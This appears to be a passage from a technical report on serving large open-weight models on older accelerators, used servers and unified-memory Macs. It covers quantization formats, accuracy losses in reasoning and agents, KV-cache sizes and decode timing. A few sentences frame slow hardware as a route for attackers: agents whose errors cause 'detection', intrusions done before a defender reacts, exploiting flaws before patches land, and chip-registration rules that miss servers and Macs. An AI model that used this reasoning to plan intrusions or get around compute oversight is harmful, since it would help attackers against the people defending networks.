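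Multiplying in INT4 works badly on the A100, even though its theoretical speed is higher still. Guo and colleagues wrote a kernel that uses 4-bit weights and activations with a scale for every 128 numbers. For large batches, it was 2.0 to 2.5 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on an RTX 3090, but less than half as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on an A100. The scales cause this difference, because after each block the chip has to convert a whole-number subtotal to floating point and rescale it. The INT4 circuits can't do that, so the chip uses its general-purpose cores, which have only a 64th of the INT4 circuits' speed on the A100, compared with a 16th on the RTX 3090. With a scale for every 32 numbers, rescaling took up 66% of the A100's time. Giving most layers far fewer scales brought the A100 to 1.2 to 1.4 times the speed of 16-bit serving.

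Nvidia has since abandoned this approach. Hopper chips run INT4 multiplication on their general-purpose cores, and Blackwell replaced INT4 with FP4 and built the rescaling into the multiplication instruction.

MXFP4 weights could also use the INT8 circuits, because doubling every value on the MXFP4 grid gives whole numbers no larger than 12, which INT8 represents exactly. Only the activations would lose precision. However, MXFP4 has a scale for every 32 weights, so frequent rescaling would again reduce the gain.

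### Which chips run which formats

Red Hat sells a supported version of vLLM, and its *Supported AI accelerator model quantization formats* lists the formats the company supports on each chip generation. "Weights only" in the table means the chip stores weights in that format and multiplies in 16 bits.

| Generation (example) | INT8 weights and activations | INT4 weights, 16-bit activations | FP8 weights and activations | NVFP4 |
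|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Turing (T4) | yes | no optimized kernel | weights only | no |
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | yes | yes | weights only | no |
| Nvidia Ada Lovelace (L40S) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia Hopper (H100) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B200) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AMD CDNA 2 (MI210) | yes | no optimized kernel | no | no |
| AMD CDNA 3 (MI300X) | yes | yes | yes | no |

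Newer chips don't always run more of the four formats. The A100 runs three in some form, while AMD's MI210, launched two years later, runs only INT8. Even Blackwell lacks INT8 kernels in vLLM. The V100 and P40 are not listed.

The lists show what the software supports, which is less than what the chips can do. They leave out MXFP4, the format of Kimi K3 and V4-Flash's experts, but vLLM has a variant of Marlin for it, according to *Open Source Model Quantization Strategies*. Support can also arrive late. In *Are these models limited to H100s?*, the user RonanMcGovern reported that an FP8 model file crashed on A100s with an error about the chip's version. A maintainer first replied that the file needed a chip with FP8 hardware but, after the discussion turned to weight-only execution, said that the real obstacle was an unfinished change to vLLM.

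### DeepSeek V4-Flash on the A100

The community version of V4-Flash for the A100 required changes to both the model and the software that runs it. Widening the model's FP8 parts to BF16 was the smaller change. The developer also had to alter SGLang, because the standard software is written for chips that can multiply FP8. According to the model card on FriendliAI, the files load only in SGLang 0.5.16 with a custom patch, not in vLLM or an unmodified SGLang.

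The developer tested the result on eight A800s with inputs of about 1,000 to 128,000 tokens and 1, 8 or 16 requests at a time. All 900 requests succeeded. The speed of 217 tokens per second for one user depends heavily on speculative decoding, which worked better with longer inputs. Each pass through the large model yielded 3.0 tokens at the shortest input length and 5.1 at the longest. Peak memory use was about 52 GB per chip. Reserving more memory for the model and its cache lowered throughput on long inputs by about 11%.

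The card's average wait of 296 milliseconds for the first token with a single user is misleading. Eight A800s running at their peak 16-bit rate would need at least 450 milliseconds on average to process inputs of these lengths. The server was probably reusing stored results for text that several prompts shared, so the figure is a poor measure of prefill speed on new text.

The card reports speeds and refers readers to DeepSeek for the model's abilities. The conversion should leave those abilities almost unchanged, since the experts' weights are the same and BF16 can represent FP8 values exactly. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, a page on the version that the developer converted, lists a score of 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

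Going back one more generation requires far more compromises. Another model card on FriendliAI describes running V4-Flash on four 32 GB V100s. To fit the model in memory, the developer deleted 96 of the 256 experts in each layer, choosing those the router relied on least, and rounded the rest to INT4. The attention kernels that V4 normally uses don't exist for the V100, so the developer wrote replacements and emulated FP8 in software. With a context of only 4,096 tokens, the model produced about 16 tokens per second for one user. That is roughly a fifteenth of what the chips' bandwidth would allow, mostly because of the improvised software. The model answered 37 of 41 questions correctly on the developer's own test, but the developer did not run that test on the full model. On short prompts, 2 to 3% of answers became incoherent.

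### Rounding after training, and training with rounding

The simplest way to quantize a finished 16-bit model is to round each weight to the nearest value, as in the example above. Better methods run sample text through the model to find which errors matter. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error so far. AWQ finds the weights that multiply the largest activations and scales them up before rounding so they lose less precision, then scales the activations down by the same factor.

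GGUF is a file format, not a rounding method. It is used by llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers as well as accelerators, and it lets each matrix have its own number of bits. A typical mixed-precision file uses few bits for the experts, since they make up most of the model, and more for attention and other sensitive parts. A file labeled "2-bit GGUF" may therefore store most of its weights in 2 bits and the rest in more.

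Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training. In each step, the model computes its output with rounded weights, while the training program keeps a more precise copy. The program calculates corrections as if the rounding had not happened and applies them to the precise copy. Over many steps, the weights reach values where rounding does little harm. Moonshot AI used this method with INT4 for Kimi K2 Thinking and with MXFP4 for Kimi K3.

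This matters for older chips because a model released in 4 bits has no better 16-bit original. An A100 that converts an MXFP4 weight to BF16 gets exactly the number that the developer's chips used, since both the 4-bit value and its power-of-two scale fit into BF16 without rounding. A 16-bit copy contains no extra information, so nearly all the added bits in the 543 GB BF16 version of V4-Flash are padding.

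Converting weights between formats of the same bit width can also be exact. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 NVFP4* describes converting the experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4 without loss. Both formats use the same grid of 4-bit values, so the converter can keep the values unchanged, split each block of 32 into two blocks of 16, and give both the original scale.

Converting between two formats of the same width can still lose precision. MXFP4 values, doubled to make them whole numbers, run from −12 to 12, while INT4 values run only from −8 to 7, so converting MXFP4 experts to INT4 means rounding them a second time. FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash W4A16 G128 GPTQ iMatrix* uses GPTQ for this conversion. The loss should be small, but a kernel that reads MXFP4 directly avoids it.

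### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Kurtić and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far of rounding after training, with more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama 3.1 models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They found FP8 practically lossless. On the harder of two sets of academic tests, INT8 kept at least 97% of the original score for every model. INT4 weights kept 96.1% for the smallest model, 97.4% for the middle one and 98.9% for the largest. GPTQ and AWQ were nearly equal on academic tests, but GPTQ did better on open-ended tasks, especially coding.

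Those models date from 2024, but newer models also keep more of their accuracy when they are larger. In a February 2026 post, Red Hat reported that NVFP4 versions kept about 99% of the original accuracy for models of 70 to 235 billion parameters and 95 to 98% for models of 7 to 14 billion.

### Long reasoning at 4 bits and below

Rounding errors have more chance to build up in a long output than in a short one. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. During decode, an error can change which token the model produces, and every later token then depends on the changed text. *Mix-Quant* (2026) contrasts this with prefill, where the text is already fixed and errors disturb the model's representation of it.

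Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured both accuracy and the length of the reasoning trace. The table gives the average score on six reasoning benchmarks and the average increase in trace length for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, a dense model with 4 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion.

| Model and method | Score at 16 bits | INT4 | INT3 | Extra tokens at INT4 | Extra tokens at INT3 |
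|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GPTQ | 72.5 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 12% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, AWQ | 72.5 | 73.2 | 45.7 | 8% | 276% |
| Qwen3-30B, GPTQ | 74.8 | 74.6 | 74.7 | 4% | 19% |
| Qwen3-30B, AWQ | 74.8 | 74.1 | 68.4 | 14% | 33% |

Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful. The losses at 3 bits are too large to be chance, and they vary greatly with the quantization method. Simple rounding can fail even at 4 bits. It cut Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 76.7 to 50.0, while GPTQ lowered the score by one question out of 30.

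Longer traces also reduce the speedup from quantization and take up more KV cache. One benchmark with Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 seconds in INT4, although Marlin produced each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

The extra thinking doesn't seem to restore accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that, across 28 combinations of model and method, the combinations that lost the most accuracy also tended to produce the longest traces. The paper suggests that overthinking is part of the damage.

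At 2 bits, models begin to repeat themselves and run out of tokens before they answer. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this effect mild in Qwen3-32B and much stronger in Qwen3-8B. In a small test in *Beyond 4 bits* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters solved 27 of 40 mathematics problems at 16 bits, 26 at 4 bits and 20 at a nominal 2 bits. The last score overstates how well 2-bit files perform, because that version replaced groups of weights with references to tables of common patterns. With the tables included, it averaged 7.23 bits per weight, more than the 4-bit version.

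Below 2 bits per weight, there are too few values to round to. Under the same rule as before, the block of eight weights from the hand example would have a scale of 0.63, and every weight would become −0.63, 0 or 0.63, with five of the eight becoming zero. Three possible values need only about 1.58 bits per weight, so a file that averages less than 2 bits has to round most of its weights about this coarsely. With the same rounding method, it should do no better than the 2-bit versions.

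Further training can recover part of the loss. *Right On Q* (2026) trains a 2-bit or 3-bit model on reasoning traces it generates itself, so that it learns from the situations its own errors lead to. At 2 bits, this method beat the best competing method by more than 10 points on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with the largest gains on long reasoning. It requires a training run, which is much more work than rounding the weights.

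For owners of older chips, the main risk is therefore shrinking a model below the bit width its developer chose. Kimi K3 loses no accuracy when run at its original 4 bits, but the 2.5-bit version that fits on eight H200s might reason noticeably worse. The trend with size suggests that K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would tolerate this better than the small models in these studies. But its developer already trained it for 4 bits, which leaves less room for further compression.

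### Agents and accumulated errors

An agent that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and one that does so on 2% of its steps completes it 13% of the time. A small loss of accuracy per step could therefore make long tasks much more likely to fail, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes 2025 results from Dong and colleagues, who found that 4-bit quantization lowered scores by 1 to 3% on tool use but by 10 to 15% on real-world applications.

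Most mistakes don't make an agent fail its task, though, because it can see the error message and try again. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, using A100s that widened 8-bit and 4-bit weights to 16 bits. Their agents handled customer requests in a simulated shop and a simulated telephone company. Using 4-bit weights didn't significantly change the final score in any of ten combinations of model and setting.

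Google's Gemma-4-31B nevertheless made many more mistakes along the way at 4 bits. At 16 bits, 19.5% of its tool calls in the telephone setting were to tools it didn't have, mostly ones that only the customer could use, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The share rose to 38.3% at 4 bits, but there was no such rise at 8 bits. Nearly all of the new errors repeated ones that the 16-bit model already made, which fits the explanation that rounding changes decisions that were already close. Qwen3.6 models almost never made this mistake at either 16 or 4 bits.

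The score stayed level because the benchmark lets an agent fail ten tool calls before it ends the task. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results with a limit of two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 4-bit versions of coding agents on programming problems and also found that final accuracy could hold steady while tool use and the kinds of failure changed.

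In Gemma's case, most of the damage went away when the software responded to each failed call with a reminder that listed the available tools and prompted the model to correct the call. The 4-bit model's calls to missing tools fell from 1,646 to 82, and its score rose to 71.3%, above the 66.7% that the 16-bit model reached without reminders. Such reminders help only when a failed step does no harm, so they don't help an agent whose first wrong action is irreversible or leads to its detection.

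## Long reasoning and the memory it fills

Every token a model writes adds to the KV cache, and a reasoning trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens before the answer begins. With 2024 model designs, the cache for a 100,000-token trace could fill most of an A100's memory. The 2026 open-weight model with the smallest cache needs less than a five-hundredth as much. This helps older chips more than new ones because older chips have less memory to spare.

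### Why every new token rereads the cache

In each attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from every token, each a list of numbers. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, set out the standard calculation for a new token:

1. Multiply its query by the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token.
2. Turn the scores into weights that add up to one.
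3. Add up the values of all those tokens, each multiplied by its weight.

Each token depends only on the ones before it, so the keys and values of earlier tokens never change and the software can store them. But each new token has a different query and different scores, so the chip has to fetch all the stored keys and values again. Over a trace of N tokens, it reads about N²/2 entries, so a trace ten times as long requires a hundred times as much cache reading.

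Batching doesn't help with this. Requests in a batch can share one read of the weights, but each trace needs its own cache, except for any opening text it shares with other requests.

### Two formulas for the size of the cache

In the original design, each attention head stores its own keys and values. In grouped attention, several heads share one set, and the cache takes

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

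The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 126 layers, and its 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. Each key and each value has 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the keys and values take 516,096 bytes per token, or 52 GB for 100,000 tokens. If every head had its own set, the same 100,000 tokens would need 826 GB.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed list of numbers per token and layer and recovers the keys and values of all heads from it:

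bytes per token = layers × latent size × bytes per number

*Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives the usual latent size as 576 numbers, including a part that records the token's position. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) stores a latent for each token in each of its 61 layers. At two bytes per number, that takes 70,272 bytes per token, or about 7 GB for 100,000 tokens.

### Compressed and sparse attention

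DeepSeek V4 also merges neighbouring tokens. According to vLLM's explanation of the design, one list of 512 numbers serves as both key and value. About half the layers store one such entry for every four tokens, and the others store one for every 128. In the 4:1 layers, a small component called an indexer scores all the compressed entries, and attention reads only the 512 highest-scoring ones. Every layer also keeps the last 128 tokens uncompressed, so the model keeps the exact wording of what it has just written.

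V4-Pro has 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second. At 16 bits, an entry takes 1,024 bytes, and the 4:1 layers add a 256-byte index key to each:

30 × (1,024 + 256) / 4 + 31 × 1,024 / 128 = 9,848 bytes per token

Compression reduces how much data the model stores, and sparse attention limits how much of it the model reads for each new token. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro stores about 10 GB but reads only about 2.3 GB per new token. Index keys account for 2 GB of that, because the indexer still has to score the whole context. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token at that length as the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it uses more active parameters.

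V4.1-Flash goes further by letting layers share a cache. According to DeepSeek's technical report, only four of the model's 40 layers produce long-range entries, and the later layers reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries per token. Each entry holds 512 numbers at 4 bits (256 bytes), their scale factors (32 bytes) and an index key (68 bytes). So the model stores 2.5 × 356 = 890 bytes per token.

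Its indexers also need less computation. The first indexer in the second half of the network scores every entry and passes on at most 16,384 candidates, and the later indexers search only those. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises the computation per token by only a quarter.

### Linear attention in Kimi K3

In linear attention, each head updates a table of fixed size, the state, with every token instead of keeping an entry for each one. Kimi K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses it, explains that the layer looks up the value that the state currently returns for the new token's key, compares it with the token's actual value and writes only the difference. If the state returns 0.8 and the value is 1.0, the layer adds 0.2 under that key. Older content fades at a rate that the model sets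 separately for each row of the table.

The weakness of linear layers is recall. In K3, each head's state has 128 rows and 128 columns, so it can keep at most 128 unrelated keys fully separate. Beyond that, the keys start to interfere with each other. Lan and colleagues note that purely linear models do worse on tasks that depend on retrieving details from a long text. K3 therefore combines 69 linear layers with 24 latent-attention layers, which can look up any earlier token exactly.

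Based on Moonshot AI's published configuration, the latent layers store 24 × 576 × 2 = 27,648 bytes per token. The linear layers hold 69 × 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, about 109 million, however long the trace is. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) lists this fixed memory as 54 MB on each of eight chips, which corresponds to 32-bit numbers and 434 MB in total. Below about 16,000 tokens, the linear layers use more memory than the latent layers.

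| Model | Bytes per token | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 516,096 | 52 GB | beyond its limit |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 70,272 | 7.0 GB | beyond its limit |
| Kimi K3 | 27,648, plus 434 MB per trace | 3.2 GB | 28 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, 16-bit cache | 9,848 | 1.0 GB | 9.8 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 8-bit and 4-bit cache | about 3,600 | 0.36 GB | 3.6 GB |
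| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 4-bit cache | 890 | 0.09 GB | 0.9 GB |

Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear layers. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that the other 24 layers are now sparse and read at most 2,048 earlier positions per token. This reduces how much the model reads at each step but not how much it must store, because a later step may need any earlier token.

Older models can also be modified to use a smaller cache. *MLAfication* (2026) converts trained models from grouped to latent attention with a limited loss of quality, and Lan and colleagues replace some of a trained model's attention layers with linear ones. Both methods require some further training.

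### How many traces fit beside the weights

Dividing the free memory by the cache size per token overestimates how many tokens fit for most of these models, because splitting each layer across several chips doesn't split their cache. Grouped attention has several sets of keys and values, so each chip can store some of them, but latent attention has only one set, which every chip needs in full. This is why Hyperstack's 32 H100s could hold only 140,352 tokens of K3's cache, with each chip storing its own 3.9 GB copy.

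LMSYS avoids the copies by dividing the cache by token position. With eight chips, each one stores every eighth token, computes attention over its own tokens, and exchanges partial results with the others once per latent layer. This lets the eight chips hold about 7.9 times as many tokens.

The next table estimates how many traces fit on 80 GB A100s at once, counting the input as part of the trace. It reserves 5 GB per chip for working space. For K3, which barely fits on 24 chips, it assumes 7 GB per chip remains for the cache, about as much as Hyperstack had. V4.1-Flash's lookup tables are in the server's ordinary memory.

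| Model | A100s | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, INT4 weights | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, 16-bit cache | 4 | 400 | 44 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, 4-bit cache | 8 | 3,000 | 380 | 39 |
| Kimi K3, cache copied to each chip | 24 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Kimi K3, cache divided by position | 24 | 80 | 35 | 5 |

The rows for V4.1-Flash and K3 cover memory only and apply only if someone has adapted the software to the A100. A server that held 3,000 traces at once would also generate each one very slowly.

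Copying the cache across chips also slows generation. With a million tokens of context, the A100s in a three-node K3 cluster would spend 13.6 milliseconds per token rereading their copies, on top of 8 milliseconds reading the weights. This would lower the ceiling for one user from 125 to 46 tokens per second. If the chips divided the cache by position instead, the ceiling would be about 100.

Speculative decoding needs extra memory in K3. When the large model rejects a proposed token, a latent layer can drop that token's entry, but a linear layer has already overwritten its state. Saving the state after each proposed token would allow the layer to recover it, but takes about 3.5 GB per trace for eight steps. LMSYS instead stores the inputs to each update and replays only the accepted ones, which takes about 0.1 GB and gives exactly the same result.

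### Smaller number formats and host memory

Software can quantize the cache as it does the weights, and the chip converts the stored numbers to 16 bits just before using them. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash's 4-bit cache to work this way. It wanted to save memory, not to speed up multiplication, and chose a format that needs no native support. It trained the model with the rounding in place and reports only a marginal loss of accuracy. It left the cache for the last 128 tokens at 8 bits because rounding does more harm there.

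vLLM stores K3.1 Pro's latent entries in FP8 or NVFP4 and its index keys in MXFP4. If the index keys have 128 numbers each, as in DeepSeek's models, the NVFP4 version takes about 9.4 KB per token, a third of K3's 16-bit cache.

A server can also move part of the cache to its ordinary memory, known as host memory, which is much larger but connected by a slow link. This is rarely worthwhile with full attention, because Llama's 52 GB would have to cross the PCIe links of four A100s for every new token, which takes 0.4 seconds even at full speed.

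Sparse attention makes it practical to keep the full record in host memory, because each step uses only a few entries. If none of the entries that V4-Pro's 4:1 layers select were already on the chip, a step would have to fetch 16 MB, which takes half a millisecond over one PCIe link. The real delay would be longer, because each layer can't start fetching until its own indexer has selected the entries. LMSYS built a system for V4 that works this way and keeps recently used entries on the chip. It raised throughput on long contexts by up to three times. That test used two B200s, so the gain on an A100 with slower links is unknown.

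### Attention kernels that older chips lack

New attention designs need new kernels, which developers write for the chips that most large customers use. LMSYS runs V4's attention with FlashMLA, a kernel that targets Hopper and Blackwell. vLLM's V4 code for Nvidia chips also mainly targets these two generations.

Without such kernels, an owner can use slower general ones. Simple kernels can be expensive even on a new chip:

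- Selecting the 512 best entries from a million-token context took more than 100 microseconds per layer with a simple method and about 15 with LMSYS's own kernel. Over V4-Pro's 30 layers, that is a difference of at least 2.6 milliseconds per pass.
- Compressing the cache entries was more than ten times as fast in LMSYS's kernel as in plain PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks.
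- LMSYS's first working version of K3 produced 44 tokens per second for one user. Merging small operations, replacing kernels and speeding up the exchanges between chips brought it to 113 on the same type of hardware.

On older chips, the cost ranges from moderate, as with the patched V4-Flash on A800s, to severe, as with the version for V100s.

K3's linear layers may be easier to move to older chips. For speculative decoding, vLLM runs them through Triton, a language whose compiler can produce code for several generations of chips.

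Another fallback for sparse models is to skip the indexer and read the whole cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* includes this option for a Qwen model. For V4-Pro with 100,000 tokens of context, it would mean reading about 0.8 GB per token, which takes an A100 0.4 milliseconds and is fast enough for decode. In prefill, every input token would attend to all earlier entries, so the amount of computation would grow with the square of the length. The model might also answer somewhat differently, because it learned to attend to only a selection of entries.

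### How long a trace takes

The following times assume that decode speed stays constant throughout the trace. This is roughly right for V4-Flash, whose speed on H200s fell by only 10% between 4,000 and 900,000 tokens of context. K3 should slow down more, because its latent layers read the entire context.

| Model and chips | Tokens/s per trace | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
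|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash, 8 A800s, one trace | 217 | 46 seconds | 8 minutes | 77 minutes |
| V4-Flash, 8 A800s, 16 traces | 77 | 2 minutes | 22 minutes | does not fit |
| K3, 32 H100s (PCIe version), one trace | 5.8 | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours | does not fit |
| K3, Blackwell chips, one trace | 423 | 24 seconds | 4 minutes | 39 minutes |

All the speeds except the H100s' include speculative decoding. The H100s are newer than the A800s but far slower here because they run a larger model and the connections between them are slow.

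### Accuracy per extra token

Users of V4.1-Flash can set its reasoning effort on a scale from 1 to 100. To train this setting, DeepSeek subtracted a penalty from the model's reward for every reasoning token, with a smaller penalty at higher effort levels. The model thus learns to stop roughly when the penalty for more reasoning would outweigh the gain in its chance of success.

Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased the average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. On DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, the score rose from 66.0% to 74.2%. The gain depends heavily on the problem's difficulty. On MathArena Apex, a set of very hard competition problems, accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6% as the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens, a gain of 0.7 percentage points per thousand extra tokens. On GPQA Diamond,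 a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in effort added only 1.3 points in total.

Effort levels between 60 and 80 reach most of the top accuracy with less than half the tokens. The last step to 100 makes agents' traces 1.6 to 1.8 times as long and adds very little accuracy. An owner of slow chips can therefore get the answer in half the time by giving up a little accuracy.

Instead of one long trace, the owner could also run several short ones and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability

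1 − (1 − p)^n

On problems like those in Apex, one long trace is better than several short ones that use the same total number of tokens. Three low-effort attempts use about as many tokens as one high-effort attempt. With p = 0.253, the formula gives a 58% chance that at least one of the three succeeds, compared with 65.6% for the single long trace. Even 58% is too high, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard, and the model will fail on some of them every time.

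For the same amount of time, several short attempts in parallel can do better than one long trace. Chips that decode a single trace have idle arithmetic capacity, which parallel attempts use. If V4.1-Flash ran at V4-Flash's speeds on the eight A800s, one trace of 86,100 tokens would take 6.6 minutes, and 16 parallel traces of 29,100 tokens each would take 6.3 minutes. The formula's upper limit for 16 attempts is 99%.

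This works only if something, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, can pick out the correct answer. Otherwise, the owner has to take the most common answer. When the model is right only a quarter of the time, that helps only if its wrong answers differ from one another.

### When a slow answer is still useful

If the problem stays the same while the model works on it, a slow chip only delays the result. A mathematical proof is as useful after five hours as after four minutes, and the same is usually true of a program, a research plan or a search for flaws in a copy of some software. The owner can leave these tasks running overnight.

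The delay defeats the purpose when the answer has a deadline. V4.1-Flash's reasoning traces averaged 4,600 tokens at low effort on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. A person in a conversation may wait 21 seconds for a trace of that length, but probably not the 13 minutes it would take at 5.8 tokens per second. In that time, a login session may expire, or someone defending a network may notice an intruder and lock them out. A software flaw loses much of its value to an attacker once its users have installed a fix, but that typically takes days or weeks, which is long enough for even the slowest setup in the table.

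Delays add up in tasks with many steps, because each step needs the result of the one before. An agent that writes 2,000 tokens in each of 100 steps takes 15 minutes at 217 tokens per second and almost ten hours at 5.8, plus the time its tools take. Adding more old machines wouldn't shorten this, but they could work on other tasks at the same time, so a large fleet of slow chips can finish many jobs a day even if each job takes all night.

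## Running very large models on used servers and unified-memory Macs

Memory is much cheaper in servers than on accelerators. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of DDR5, the current type of server memory, at about $3 per GB, compared with $30 for the stacked memory on data-centre accelerators. Large Macs also have a lot of memory for their price. A rule that registers AI chips would probably not cover ordinary servers or Macs.

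### Plenty of memory, little arithmetic

Mixture-of-experts models can run at usable speeds from slow memory because they read only a small share of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token. Wang and colleagues tested it on a server with two AMD EPYC 9355 processors and 1.15 TB of memory, which the processors can read at up to 1,228 GB per second. At 8 bits per parameter, that bandwidth allows at most 33 tokens per second, compared with less than two for a dense model of the same total size.

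The processors also have enough compute for decode. They can do about 50 operations for every byte they read, and generating a token for one user takes two operations per 8-bit (one-byte) parameter. They fall far behind in prefill.

### Everything in server memory

In the simplest arrangement, the software loads the whole model into the server's memory, and the processor does all the computing.

A used server with two processors and DDR4, the previous type of memory, reads at most about 410 GB per second. A 4-bit version of DeepSeek-R1 takes up 404 GB and reads about 22 GB per token, so this server can generate at most 18 tokens per second. Good software reaches about half of such limits. Kimi K3 reads 130 GB per token, so it could not exceed three tokens per second on this server, which would also need 2 TB of memory. A user on Moonshot AI's download page guessed that four EPYC processors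 with DDR5 might reach five tokens per second, for at least $10,000. That speed is plausible because it is about half of what their memory bandwidth would allow.

Long inputs are the main weakness. With inputs of 20,000 to 32,000 tokens, Wang and colleagues found that prefill on the processors was more than ten times slower than their own method, which uses a graphics card. Prefill for 32,000 tokens takes more than four minutes on the processors.

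*GLM-4.7-Flash IQ5_K Benchmark* measures how much a graphics card speeds up a small model, with 30 billion parameters, on one EPYC server. The processor alone processed 100 prompt tokens per second and generated 20 tokens per second. Moving everything except the experts to the card raised prompt processing to 1,635 tokens per second and generation to 67.

### Attention on a graphics card, experts in server memory

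This hybrid arrangement gives the card the parameters that every token uses. For DeepSeek-R1, they take about 17 GB at 8 bits, which fits on a gaming card. The processors keep the experts. Each layer then works as follows:

1. The card computes attention and runs the router, which takes about 0.35 milliseconds on Wang and colleagues' machine.
2. The card sends the token's data, a list of 7,168 numbers, to the processors.
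3. The processors read the eight chosen experts from memory, multiply, and send back the result, in about 0.45 milliseconds.

This takes about 50 milliseconds per token over 61 layers. KTransformers, the best-known program of this kind, produced 16 tokens per second with a 4-bit DeepSeek-V3 on two Intel processors, and 22 when it also changed the routing. Wang and colleagues calculate that the run at 16 tokens per second used only about half of the server's memory bandwidth.

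Their own system ran the unaltered 8-bit DeepSeek-R1 at 21.5 tokens per second, with one of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards handling attention. If the processors and the card both read memory at full speed, each token would take 26 milliseconds, which would limit the system to 39 tokens per second. A 4-bit version ran at 28 tokens per second.

For prefill, the system runs the experts on the card. It streams the whole model through the card's memory, loading the next experts while the card computes with the current ones. Moving 671 GB over the card's PCIe link takes about 11 seconds regardless of input length, so the system uses the processors for inputs of up to 4,000 tokens. One RTX 5090 handled 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds, and two handled 45,000. Wang and colleagues estimate that KTransformers, which runs the experts on the processors, would need about 100 seconds for 32,000 tokens.

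An RTX 3090 could do the same job more slowly. Moving the model over its older PCIe link would take 21 seconds, and the arithmetic on 32,000 tokens would take 33 seconds at the card's peak rate. In practice, the job would probably take about a minute.

A used DDR4 server has a third of the memory bandwidth of Wang and colleagues' machine. They report that the experts take about 60% of decode time, so tripling that time would lower decode speed from 28 tokens per second to about 13. This estimate assumes the 4-bit version, because their 8-bit code relies on an instruction that AMD's server processors have only had since 2022.

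Serving a second user raises total throughput somewhat, because the card can work on one request while the processors work on the other. Two users received 16.8 tokens per second each. With six users, the total hardly rose, and each received fewer than six tokens per second.

### Unified-memory Macs and the ds4 engine

In a unified-memory Mac, the processor and graphics cores share one pool of memory, so the graphics cores can read the entire model without a PCIe link. A Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip has up to 512 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 819 GB per second. A MacBook Pro with an M5 Max has up to 128 GB at 614 GB per second. Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine, also has unified memory, with 128 GB at 273 GB per second.

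Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, wrote an engine for such machines in 2026. It is called ds4, or DwarfStar, and he built it around DeepSeek V4-Flash. Sanfilippo's *DwarfStar* describes a mixed recipe that cuts only the routed experts to about 2 bits. A forum post about a version for Nvidia's machine, *DeepSeekV4-Flash hybrid quant, 1x DGX Spark*, gives the details:

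| Part of the model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| Experts, first two of their three matrices | 2.06 |
| Experts, third matrix | 2.62 |
| Attention and other dense layers | 8 |
| Tables that turn tokens into numbers and back | 16 |

The V4-Flash file with 2-bit routed experts takes 85 GiB, about 2.6 bits per parameter, and fits on a machine with 96 or 128 GB of memory. Reducing the experts from 4 bits to 2 saves much more space than time, because they make up about 98% of the model's parameters but only about half of those it reads per token. The data read per token therefore falls only from about 10 GB to 8.5 GB. On an M3 Ultra with a short prompt, the 2-bit version produced 36.9 tokens per second and the 4-bit version 35.5.

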